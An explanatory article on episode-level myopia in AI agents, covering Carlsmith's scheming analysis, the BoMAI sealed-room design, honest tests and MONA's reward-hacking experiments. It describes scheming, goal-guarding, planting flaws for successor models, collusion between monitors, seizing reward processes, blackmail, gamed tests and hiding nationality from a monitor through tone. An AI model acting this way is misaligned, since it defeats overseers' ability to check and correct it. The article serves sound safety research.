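# Episode-level myopia with long episodes: can an AI agent plan for days yet care about nothing after the task ends?

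## Episodes, horizons and two kinds of short-sightedness

An AI agent has episode-level myopia if it works for reward in its current task and gives no weight to anything that happens after the task ends. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and reward. AI safety researchers are interested in it because such an agent has little reason to gather money, computers or influence for use after the task ends. The agent can still plan ahead within the task, even a week ahead if the task lasts that long.

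### Reward, return and episode

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent observes something about its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In a language-model agent, the network's weights encode this rule. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent more often takes the kinds of action that brought more reward.

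A single reward is a poor guide for training, since it may depend more on an action fifty steps earlier than on the latest one. Training therefore aims to maximize the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Most methods also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps further away counts for about a third as much, and with γ at 0, only the next reward counts.

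An episode is a stretch of an agent's activity whose rewards are added into one total, which resets before the next episode. The rewards may come at every step or only at the end. A game of chess and a run through a maze are both episodes. For a coding agent, an episode might be one assignment, graded at the end. When researchers write that an agent "cares" about a reward, they mean that its choices depend on how they affect that reward.

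Writers on AI agents often don't distinguish the episode from other units of time. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, tries to separate them. It defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, from a starting state to success, failure or time-out. A session is a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent, with limits set by the interface. One session can contain several episodes, and one episode can span several sessions if the system saves its state in between. The context window is the amount of text a model can attend to at once. An episode can continue after the window fills if the surrounding software keeps summarising the text.

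Task length is another source of confusion. Chen and colleagues explain that the "time horizon" in reports of AI progress is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes at a fixed success rate, such as 50%. An agent may finish in an afternoon what takes a person three days. The time horizon measures ability, not how far ahead an agent's incentives reach. That depends on which rewards are included in the sum.

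### Three objectives

Write R(t) for the reward at step t, and T for the last step of the current episode. An agent at step t could aim at any of these sums:

- **To the end of the episode:** R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T)
- **Over a rolling horizon of h steps:** R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(t+h)
- **Over all future episodes:** R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …, without end

The sum to the end of the episode has T − t terms, one fewer after each step. In an episode of 72 hourly steps, the agent has 72 hours of reward to care about at the start, 12 after hour 60, and none after hour 72. But the rolling sum always has h terms, so an agent with a rolling horizon of 72 hours looks ahead to hour 72 at the start and to hour 132 at hour 60.

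The shrinking sum changes behaviour near the end of an episode. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues showed this with a two-state puzzle in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The agent starts in a safe state, where each step gives no reward. At any step it can jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and −1 for every step after it. In an episode of T steps, the best policy is to stay put for T − 1 steps and jump on the last, because the penalties would come after the episode ends and so don't count. A simulated one-legged robot trained to travel as far as possible behaved similarly. It hopped along efficiently, then threw itself forward and fell as time ran out. An agent can time its behaviour this way only if it knows, or can work out, how much time remains. Otherwise, its best policy in the puzzle is never to jump.

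An agent that maximises a rolling sum can put off collecting a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe a world with one prize that grows while the agent waits: 1/2 at once, 2/3 a step later, 3/4 a step after that. An agent with a horizon of two steps compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next step, and waits. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. It keeps waiting forever and earns nothing. An agent with a fixed end would wait until the last step that counts and then collect the prize. Lattimore and Hutter call the fixed-end agent time-consistent, meaning that it never revises a plan just because time has passed, and show that the rolling-horizon agent is not. They add that this seldom causes problems in practice for game-playing programs, which often search to a fixed depth.

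For safety, though, what matters more is how far a rolling horizon reaches. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound for the case with discounting. If no reward is larger than R_max, the value of a policy over h steps differs from its value over an unlimited future by at most γ^h × R_max/(1 − γ). Take γ = 0.99 and h = 500. The difference is then at most about 0.66 R_max, while the unlimited sum can reach 100 R_max. A long rolling horizon is close to no limit at all. (In the formula that De Asis and colleagues use, the window also stops at the end of the task if the task has one. It rolls on indefinitely only when the work does.)

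A short rolling horizon may also lengthen. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009), a paper in mathematical finance, points out that a planner who takes account of tomorrow's decisions has to consider tomorrow's horizon, which lies a day further out. The planner may as well adopt that horizon today, and repeating the argument extends it into the distant future. An agent need not take this step, since it can predict its later aims without sharing them. But if it treated those aims as its own, its horizon would have no effective limit, whatever the value of h. This cannot begin within an episode that has a fixed end, because today's planner and tomorrow's both plan up to the same last step.

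### A three-day software job

Suppose a company gives an agent three days to move its billing system to a new database, and a full day's work earns 10 points. On day one, the agent could spend half the day on a test suite, giving up 5 points. The tests would catch faults before the company's final checks, which would save 20 points on day three. On day two, the agent could give up another 5 points to spend half the day on documentation. That would save 15 points on day 32, when the company gives the same agent, or a copy of it, another job on the same system.

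Now run the job with three agents, one for each objective. They have the same skills.

| Objective | Counts on day one | Counts on day three | Test suite | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of the episode | Days 1 to 3 | Day 3 | Writes it | Skips it |
| Rolling horizon of three days | Days 1 to 3 | Days 3 to 5 | Writes it | Skips it for now |
| All future episodes | Every day | Every later day | Writes it | Writes it, unless γ is low |

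The agent with the episode objective writes the tests, because giving up 5 points on day one gains it 20 on day three, and both days count. It skips the documentation. The notes would help when it starts a new episode on day 32, but that benefit has no weight in its decision on day two, even though the same network will do the later job.

An agent with a rolling horizon makes the same two choices as the episode agent on days one and two, so an observer could not tell them apart until day three. If a quick fix would earn 3 extra points that evening but lose 12 on day four, when the billing run fails, the episode agent applies it. The rolling agent does not, because day four is inside its window. If keeping a copy of the company's passwords would lose 1 point on day three but make day five's work 6 points easier, the rolling agent keeps them, while the episode agent has no reason to. The rolling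 agent will also write the documentation on day 30, when its window reaches day 32, if it can still do so for 5 points.

The agent that counts all future episodes writes both the tests and the documentation, provided it does not discount too steeply. At γ = 0.99 per day, the 15 points that lie 30 days ahead are worth about 11 on day two, well above the cost. At γ = 0.9 they are worth about 0.6, so the agent skips the documentation. A strong discount can therefore make an agent with no boundary act like one with a boundary. However, discounting never reduces the weight of future reward to zero, so a large enough reward next month would still change what the agent does.

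The episode agent will still write documentation if it is rewarded for doing so before the episode ends. If the company's reviewer reads the notes on day three and adds 8 points for good ones, the agent will write them. But it will write them to satisfy the reviewer, and will improve them only in ways the reviewer can judge. Whatever the agent does to prepare for next month therefore depends on someone's estimate, made before the episode ends, of what will be needed then.

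### Two ways to be short-sighted

All three agents wrote the test suite. A fourth agent with a one-day horizon would not, because writing the tests on day one loses 5 points and earns nothing back by evening. This agent is short-sighted in a different way from the episode agent. The episode agent plans across the whole episode but cares about nothing after it ends, while the one-day agent never looks more than a day ahead.

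In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) take the short horizon to its extreme. Their agent learns only from the reward for its next action, which they describe as setting γ to 0 or the horizon to one step. To make the agent useful over longer tasks, they add to each reward an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. Such an agent might still write the test suite on day one, but it would do so because the overseer approves of test suites, not because of what happens on day three.

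The word "myopia" covers both caring only about the next reward and caring only about the current episode, and much of the confusion between them comes from small examples in which they lead to the same behavior. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post on myopia as a safety property, calls an agent with a discount factor of zero "time-limited myopic" and then describes a world with one button, which earns 1 point in this episode and loses 10 in the next. Each episode consists of one choice, so both kinds of agent press the button. They would behave differently in a longer episode with a second button whose 10-point loss arrives later in the same episode. The agent with a discount factor of zero would press that button too, but the agent that cares about the whole episode would not.

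*Generative, Episodic Objectives for Safe AI*, a post from October 2022, uses "myopic" only for proposals that remove foresight even within an episode, and "episodic" for objectives that stop at the episode's end. It prefers episodic objectives because a limit on episode length may be easier to analyse and build.

Here, "episode-level myopia" means that the agent cares about nothing after the episode ends, and "within-episode horizon" means how far ahead it plans during the episode. A developer can set the two independently. In a week-long episode, for example, the agent could plan up to a week ahead or never more than an hour ahead.

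### The intuitive and the incentivized episode

So far, the agents' objectives have been assumed. A real model gets whatever objective it has from training, and a developer calling something an episode doesn't ensure that training will limit the model's objective to it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power, and he distinguishes two concepts of an episode.

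The intuitive episode is the natural unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user, usually because they give a reward at the end of it. The incentivized episode is the period whose consequences training directly pushes the model to care about. It lasts as long as an action's effects can still influence how training updates the model's weights.

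Carlsmith illustrates the incentivized episode with a training run that begins on January 1 and ends on July 1. The incentivized episode in this run cannot be longer than six months, whatever the developers call an episode. No weight update could have responded to anything that happened after July 1, so training never penalised the model for neglecting consequences more than six months away. The incentivized episode can also be shorter, lasting only ten minutes if each update depends on nothing beyond a ten-minute exercise.

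The two units often match, because developers tend to pick episodes that end with a reward and a reset, but they can differ. In a second experiment with the one-legged robot, Pardo and colleagues cut its training into episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. At each cut-off the algorithm added an estimate of the reward that would have followed, so the robot no longer benefited from falling over at step 200. Although each 200-step stretch was called an episode, the training deliberately rewarded the robot for taking later steps into account.

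The mismatch can also arise by accident. Carlsmith imagines an agent for which each day is labelled an episode. Each day it can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training pushes the agent to give the points, the day is not the incentivized episode. In experiments on simple agents, some training algorithms had this effect and others did not. So in the three-day job, neither the company nor the laboratory that trained the agent can tell from its project plan where the incentivized episode ends.

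Even if the incentivized episode is measured correctly, a model may end up with goals that extend further in time than anything training rewarded. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. It might learn to want gold coins within the ten minutes, or to want them over all time. If both goals lead to the same behavior during those ten minutes, the reward does not distinguish between them. He calls the second kind a beyond-episode goal. *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly distinguishes myopic training, which concerns the reward, from myopic cognition, which concerns what the model computes, and warns that the training does not guarantee the cognition.

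Saying that an agent "has three-day episodes" can therefore mean that its developers grade it every three days, that training pushed it to care about three days of consequences, or that it actually cares only about consequences within three days. Safety arguments from episode-level myopia require the third meaning to be true, but developers can usually observe only the grading.

### Reward hacking, scheming and the question of length

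The episode boundary affects two dangers very differently. The first is reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as achieving a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. Reward hacking is multi-step when it takes several actions, including at least two that are each necessary but not sufficient alone. On the three-day job, an agent whose own tests form part of its grade could write very easy tests on day one and pass them with poor code on day three. Both actions fall inside one episode, so an agent with perfect episode-level myopia can do this, and longer episodes leave more room for such plans. Reducing the problem requires a shorter within-episode horizon or better grading.

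Scheming is performing well in training to gain power later in pursuit of a beyond-episode goal. A schemer on the billing job might do flawless work for three days so that the company trusts it with more next month. An agent that gives no weight to next month has no motive to do that. This agent most resembles an on-episode reward seeker, a model whose final goal is high reward on the current episode. Such a model may cheat its graders, but it gains nothing by behaving well now to get an opportunity in a later episode.

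The strongest early statements of the argument assume a short or tightly closed episode. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes an idealised agent that shares a sealed room with a human operator, in an episode that ends when the operator leaves. The agent gains nothing from influencing the outside world, because its actions can only have effects there after the episode's rewards are settled. *Generative, Episodic Objectives for Safe AI* relies on a time limit instead of a sealed room. It claims that episodes of less than about ten human-equivalent hours prevent the dangerous kind of ambition, because a human-level system has no realistic way to carry out a serious hostile act that would benefit it within hours. The post gives no experimental evidence for that figure, and its argument is about human-level systems.

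An agent that does a three-day job, or runs a project for a week with access to the internet, has neither protection, though its episode still ends. Researchers disagree about whether episodes can last days or weeks, preserving most of the agent's usefulness, while its indifference to everything afterwards still supports the arguments for its safety. Some think the boundary is worth having even when the episode is long. Others hold that the horizon inside the episode must also be short, since a week leaves time for elaborate reward hacking and perhaps for seizing power. A third view is that any boundary sacrifices too much usefulness, because the work people most want from agents yields its benefits over months or years. They disagree partly about value and partly about matters of fact: whether training and memory leave the boundary intact, whether a model's goals stop at it, how soon gaining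 power becomes worth the effort, and whether an agent with two days of reward still ahead of it will let someone switch it off.

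## The case for a boundary at the end of the episode

A boundary is meant to remove an agent's motive for seeking power, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent being too weak to get it. The most rigorous attempt is Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), the idealised agent that shares a sealed room with a human operator. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) sets out the design and proves several theorems about it, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, by the same researchers, extends the work. Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. But its designers can write down exactly what it maximises, which nobody can do for a trained language model.

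### A sealed room with one door

BoMAI acts by printing text on a screen. The operator types text back and enters a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the room's only door is shut. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door unlocks. Every remaining step gets a reward of 0, which gives BoMAI a reason to keep the operator inside. The next episode starts when an operator returns and begins it. A time limit stops any episode from lasting forever.

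The designers take the sealing seriously. Their proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete walls, and explosives that destroy everything if the pressure in either rises. They even consider whether the operator could signal to the outside by moving around and blocking neutrinos. (A person blocks about one every few years.)

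Each episode has m steps, numbered from 0 to m − 1. At step j of episode i, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1)

where r(i, j) is the reward at that step. This is the sum to the end of the episode, and no reward from episode i + 1 appears in it. BoMAI does remember earlier episodes. It calculates the expected value using whichever model of the world looks most probable given everything it has seen so far. It learns from the past without caring about later episodes.

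An agent with no such boundary would behave very differently. Hutter had earlier devised AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward over its whole lifetime. If there were any plan for taking over the world and then controlling its own reward, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* argues, AIXI would find the plan and carry it out. The case for thinking that BoMAI would not has four steps:

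1. BoMAI chooses actions only for the reward they bring in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and the episode ends before the operator can leave.
3. By then, the operator has already given all of the episode's rewards.
4. So no change to the outside world can increase the sum that BoMAI maximises.

Suppose BoMAI could talk the operator into carrying a copy of it out of the room, and the copy could control every bank in the world a week later. This plan would add nothing to BoMAI's reward for the current episode, so BoMAI would have no reason to prefer it to answering the operator's question. Cohen and colleagues claim that BoMAI would keep working on its task even if it became omniscient, so the argument doesn't depend on BoMAI failing to think of the plan. BoMAI might still seek power inside the room, where the operator decides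 its reward.

### False beliefs and rewards in memory

These four steps describe the actual world, but BoMAI acts on beliefs it has to learn from experience. If it wrongly believed that events outside could change its current reward, it might try to bring those events about. Good predictions don't rule this out, because BoMAI's model could be right about everything that follows from its usual behaviour and still be wrong about what would happen if it tried something new.

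The designers also point out that the computer stores rewards in memory, which can change. BoMAI might believe that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is whatever number a certain memory cell ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both beliefs fit all the evidence. But an agent with the second belief could see a benefit in tricking the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that later alters the cell, because it would believe that events after the episode can still affect the episode's reward.

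Cohen and colleagues try to prevent both problems by biasing BoMAI's initial beliefs. BoMAI considers many possible world-models, each a computer program that takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards. It gives each program a prior probability and updates it as evidence comes in. Every program has two kinds of working memory. One has a fixed number of cells, ℓ, and is all the program can use during an episode. The other is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes, when it cannot output rewards. A program's prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where the designers choose β between 0 and 1. The 2021 version also penalises programs for having more internal states, since these can store information too. With β at 0.01, a program that needs ten extra cells starts with a prior probability 10²⁰ times smaller.

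Because the room is sealed, a program can predict everything that happens in an episode while treating the outside world as frozen. It can compute outside events between episodes, when memory is unlimited. A program in which the episode's reward depends on what the operator does after leaving must compute those events before it outputs the reward, while memory is scarce, so it needs more memory cells and gets less weight. If β is small enough, BoMAI should settle on a program that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode. An agent that uses such a program expects to gain nothing by interfering with the outside world.

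### What the theorems prove

The theorems about BoMAI's intelligence involve a second person, a human mentor, who chooses all the actions in some episodes. BoMAI asks for the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. The theorems assume that the possibilities BoMAI considers include both the true world and the mentor's true way of choosing actions. Then the squared probabilities of asking for the mentor have a finite expected sum over all episodes, so the probability of asking approaches zero. BoMAI's predictions converge on the truth, both for the mentor's way of acting and for its own. In the long run, its expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's.

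A world-model is "benign" if, in that model, the current episode's rewards do not depend on outside events that the episode's actions cause. The safety theorem shows that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models, and never goes back, approaches 1. The theorem assumes that any model that is accurate enough but not benign takes up more memory than a perfectly accurate one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

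The evidence for the space assumption is thin. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* compares neural networks that did well on ten simulated control tasks, using the width of each network's widest layer as a rough measure of memory. For a pendulum, whose state takes 3 numbers to describe, a width of 8 was enough. The hardest walking robot, whose state takes 24 numbers, needed a width of 1,600. Larger environments generally required wider networks, but the comparison did not test the assumption itself, which is that a model of the room plus the outside world always needs more memory than a model of the room alone. The paper presents the comparison as a sign that researchers could test the assumption, not as a conclusive test.

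The theorem also puts no limit on how many episodes pass before BoMAI becomes reliably unambitious. For the period before that, the designers have only an informal argument that BoMAI should learn very early that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, since the mentor could demonstrate the effect of opening the door in a few episodes.

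### Persuasion and blackmail

An unambitious agent can still give bad answers. BoMAI's designers acknowledge that it has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover the mistake and try again. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, the operators can ask for a new one, and in the next episode ask for the best argument that the new proposal will fail. BoMAI gains nothing by defending its earlier answer, because the reward for that answer is already fixed. Its indifference to other episodes therefore helps the operators check its work.

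BoMAI's designers take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no incentive to call off the threat. The designers reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. They add that an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat BoMAI could make. The first reply is weaker than it looks, because BoMAI's answers are useful only if someone acts on them. An operator who leaves with a new cancer treatment and gives it to patients is acting on BoMAI's answer, and may be unable to tell whether the treatment is safe.

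### Carlsmith's argument from training

BoMAI is indifferent to later episodes because its designers wrote its objective that way. A language-model agent gets its goals from training, so the case for its indifference has to start with what training rewards. Carlsmith gives the basic argument while estimating how likely scheming is. He does not propose long episodes as a compromise between usefulness and safety.

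The argument is that training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the incentivized episode, because no weight update depends on what happens then. But training penalises the model if it gives up reward in the current episode for something later. In the three-day billing job, an agent that spends half a day on documentation for next month loses 5 points, and training makes it less likely to do so again.

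Carlsmith concludes that this argument applies "in equal force" to episodes of five minutes and of a month. He imagines a model that takes an action and then receives updates that depend on the action's effects a month later. This training pushes the model to think a month ahead, but puts no direct pressure on it to care about distant galaxies in the far future. If he is right, a developer could lengthen the episode from an hour to a week and get an agent that plans for the whole week, without giving it any direct incentive to care about the week after.

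Long episodes also have an advantage over short episodes graded on predicted long-term results. Suppose a developer wants an agent to raise profits over the next year, and trains it on short episodes that reward actions that seem likely to raise profits in the long run. If this works, Carlsmith points out, the agent comes to care about long-term profit itself, so the developer has deliberately created a beyond-episode goal. The developer's predictions are also less precise than real results, and might not show, for example, whether a plan that makes the company successful in three years will harm other people along the way. For a task that takes a week, the developer can instead make the episode a week long and grade what actually happened.

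The argument has an important gap. A schemer that performs well throughout training gives up no reward, so training doesn't penalise it for its long-term goal. Although the argument may be equally strong for episodes of five minutes and a month, Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice reasoning about distant consequences. He lists training on shorter-horizon tasks among the fairly simple ways developers might reduce the risk of scheming.

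### The safety arguments that depend on indifference

If training does produce an agent that gives no weight to later episodes, the agent lacks several motives that make a schemer dangerous:

- It has no reason to hide its faults in tests. A schemer behaves well in a test because failing would cost it influence later. An agent that cares only about the current episode will misbehave in a test if that brings more reward before the test ends.
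- It has no reason to protect its present goals from retraining. Carlsmith describes "goal-guarding" schemers, which perform well partly to stop training from changing what they want. Retraining that happens after the episode makes no difference to anything an episode-bound agent cares about.
- It has no reason to work for later copies of itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, uses "early undermining" for subversive acts that pay off when developers deploy future models. An agent doing safety research might, for example, plant a flaw in the tools that developers will use to examine its successor. This would bring it no reward in the current episode.
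- It has little reason to cover for other copies. Developers may use one copy of a model to monitor another. If the monitor cares only about its own reward, it does best by reporting misbehaviour, as long as developers can recognise a correct report when they see one.

Some of these arguments may fail if the agent cares even slightly about what happens after the episode. Redwood Research considers an agent that mainly wants reward now but also has a slight wish for long-term power. In a test, the large immediate reward would probably still determine what it does. But the agent may be able to plant a flaw while giving up almost no reward and with little chance that anyone will find it, so the slight wish could be enough to make it do so. The same applies to a monitor that is confident nobody else will notice an attack.

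### Honest tests

An agent that cares only about reward within the episode has no motive to hide this, which suggests a way to find out what an agent wants. In an "honest test", developers put the model in an isolated container, give it full control over its own weights and training, and truthfully tell it so. They then watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum or does something else undesirable. An on-episode reward seeker should set its reward to the maximum. It will probably understand that the developers may then decide not to deploy it, but by then it will have collected the reward. A schemer would avoid doing this because it would want to be deployed.

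If the model takes the reward, the developers have strong evidence that something is wrong with its goals. A refusal is much less informative, because the model may have good goals, it may be scheming, or it may want the reward but not believe the offer.

The model has good reason to doubt that an offer to let it change its reward is genuine. The developers could stop it as soon as it began, and then train it not to do so again. Redwood Research suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty, or train the model to trust them, but warns that neither may work. Correcting the model through training every time it takes the reward could make things worse, because it might learn that such offers are never genuine. It would then pass all later tests with its goals unchanged.

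Longer episodes make the test harder to design. Suppose the offer comes on the first morning of a three-day job. If the agent expects the developers to notice by noon and cancel the job, it could lose the reward for the remaining two and a half days by accepting. Their reaction would fall inside the episode, so the agent has a reason to hide its wishes. The test would have to be a separate, short episode, and the agent would have to believe that it was.

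Developers could get other evidence by keeping some of their best grading methods out of training and using them only to check for reward hacking. They might also catch the agent trying to seize control of its reward during ordinary work. A schemer can wait months for a safe opportunity, but an on-episode reward seeker has only the current episode, so it is more likely to make an attempt that people notice. Redwood Research therefore thinks developers would probably see strong signs of misalignment before such agents became dangerous. It adds that competition might lead developers to deploy the model anyway, or to train away the signs.

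### A week on the open internet

Suppose a company gives an agent a web browser, an email account and a payment card, and has it run the company's online shop for a week. The agent receives one reward, on Friday evening. The argument for BoMAI's safety applies only in part to this agent.

The company can't be sure that the shop agent cares only about reward in the current episode. BoMAI does by definition, but for the shop agent this is a prediction about what training produced. Carlsmith's argument makes the prediction more plausible but doesn't establish it.

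The claim that the agent cannot affect the outside world until the episode ends is false here. An email it sends on Monday can bring in money or help by Wednesday. If on Thursday it gains control of the system that grades it, it benefits on Friday. Carlsmith accepts that a reward seeker with month-long episodes would have an incentive to support attempts to seize the reward process if they would pay off within the month. The reply to the concern about blackmail also fails, because an agent with an email account can carry out a threat without the operator's help.

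The reward is final when the episode ends only if the company has finished grading the work by then. BoMAI's operator gives the rewards before leaving the room. The shop's owner may not know on Friday how many customers will return their purchases, and might prefer to wait until the end of the month. Three more weeks of consequences can then affect the reward, so the incentivized episode is longer than a week. Grading on Friday avoids this but gives the owner less information.

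The safety theorem does not carry over at all to an agent on the internet. The agent's reward there depends on outside events that its actions cause, so an accurate world-model would not be benign. A model in which the outside world is frozen would fail to predict even the reply to an email, so a prior that favoured such models would make the agent worse at its job.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. If the shop agent cares only about reward up to Friday, then power that becomes useful only after Friday is worth nothing to it, so it has no reason to spend years earning people's trust or to hide money for a job next spring. The arguments about tests, retraining and later copies also hold, because they depend only on the agent being indifferent to what happens after the episode. An agent with internet access can be just as indifferent as one in a sealed room.

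The agent must also be right about when its episode ends. Redwood Research thinks an agent probably couldn't permanently disempower humanity before receiving its reward if the reward comes after one small piece of work, such as building a single training environment. It is much more worried about an agent that thinks its whole deployment is one episode. If the shop's owner grades the agent every Friday, but the agent believes all its weeks at the shop count towards one reward, it has as much reason to gather power for next month as for tomorrow.

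## The case for a short horizon inside the episode too

Even if the shop agent cares about nothing after the episode ends, it still has a week to earn its reward dishonestly. On Monday it could create a second login to the accounting system, which would look like routine housekeeping. On Thursday it could use that login to add false sales before Friday's grading.

Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA at Google DeepMind, expect such plans to become harder to catch as tasks get longer, because there are more possible plans, early actions can weaken the checks on later ones, and the agent may reach situations its evaluators have never seen. Their example of a plan nobody understood is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a baffling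 move that wins is a good move. A baffling plan that earns the shop agent a high reward might be brilliant, or it might have fooled the grader, and the owner may be unable to tell which.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward, which works only for hacks they notice. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and the developers add a penalty. A capable agent trained on the whole episode's reward might then learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA is meant to work even when nobody notices the hack.

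### What MONA rewards

Ordinary training and MONA can use exactly the same feedback. They differ in which rewards they credit to which action. Ordinary training without discounting credits the action at step t with every reward to the end of the episode, R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T). MONA keeps only the first of these and adds an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later, called the approval, A(t+1):

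R(t+1) + A(t+1)

The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model, but the approval must not depend on the action's later results. In practice, developers record a run, split it into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and apply a standard training algorithm as if each step were a separate episode.

The billing job shows the difference. Suppose, as before, that the agent's own tests form part of its grade, and that a reviewer on day one gives 5 points for any correct tests. The agent's code will score 20 points on day three if the tests are easy, but 12 if they are thorough, because thorough tests expose some faults. Ordinary training credits the day-one choice with 25 points for easy tests and 17 for thorough ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both choices with 5 points, so it doesn't train the agent to favour easy tests. If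 the reviewer adds even 1 point for thoroughness, the agent learns to write thorough tests. It then scores 12 on day three instead of 20, so MONA has produced the worse agent by the company's own measure.

Approval doesn't help much without the short horizon. Many developers already reward individual steps, a practice called process supervision. But if the algorithm also credits each action with later rewards, the agent learns to take steps that look good and set up a reward hack.

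Farquhar and colleagues express the difference as a theorem about what the agent has an incentive to influence. For an ordinary agent, this includes every later state and reward in the episode, while for a MONA agent it includes only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its present action, so MONA doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as a chatbot flattering its user.

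### Three experiments and one that failed

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended mainly on the fraction of the tests it passed. The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and the researchers trained the model ten times with each method. They also told the model that it was a "bad programmer", because it was already too good at such problems for training to show any improvement.

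After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. It earned less training reward than the ordinary agent, but its code did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

The second experiment was about hidden reasoning. The same kind of model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7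 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 by learning to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the monitor almost never caught it. For a Welsh teacher who should be accepted according to the data, the agent wrote that her debts were very low for her income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that she had very little disposable income. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

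In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. The researchers suspect the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training. If so, removing the monitor would not have prevented the hidden signalling.

The third experiment used a simple grid world called Camera Dropbox, where an agent can plan over up to 50 steps. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode as soon as it sees a box go in, so the agent is supposed to deliver one box. But it can push a box in front of the camera and then deliver both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from data the MONA team released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the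 job as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never blocked the camera and did the job as intended in 99.9%.

MONA might have succeeded here only because the agent never came across the hack. To check, Farquhar and colleagues started training with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. Training with MONA removed this habit in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the intended behaviour.

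They also report a failed experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried some ways to collude, including a code in which an opening bid of 0.0001 meant a high spending limit and 0.01 a low one. But they always went back to honest bidding, as they did under MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

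### What the short horizon costs

In the loan and grid-world experiments, the only reward the agent lost under MONA was reward the researchers didn't want it to earn. But the researchers designed all three environments to tempt the agent into cheating, so we can't infer from these results how much reward an agent would lose under MONA on a task where ordinary training finds honest plans. The coding and loan tasks also had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about a job that takes days.

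Two theorems describe what MONA could achieve with good approval. If the approval equals the reward that the best possible policy could expect to earn from each resulting situation, MONA finds a policy that earns as much as ordinary training could. If it equals the reward a human expert could expect to earn by finishing the job from there, MONA's policy earns at least as much as the expert. Both theorems measure success by the reward and assume perfect training. Neither theorem is much help with a plan like Move 37, which MONA would probably never teach because no overseer would have approved of it in advance.

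For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in 2025 not to use MONA on the systems of the time. They thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They expected this to change as systems became more capable, especially if models could copy themselves to other computers.

### A dial between safety and performance

A developer doesn't have to choose between one step and the whole episode. MONA can also credit an action with the next h rewards and use approval for everything beyond them:

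R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(t+h) + A(t+h)

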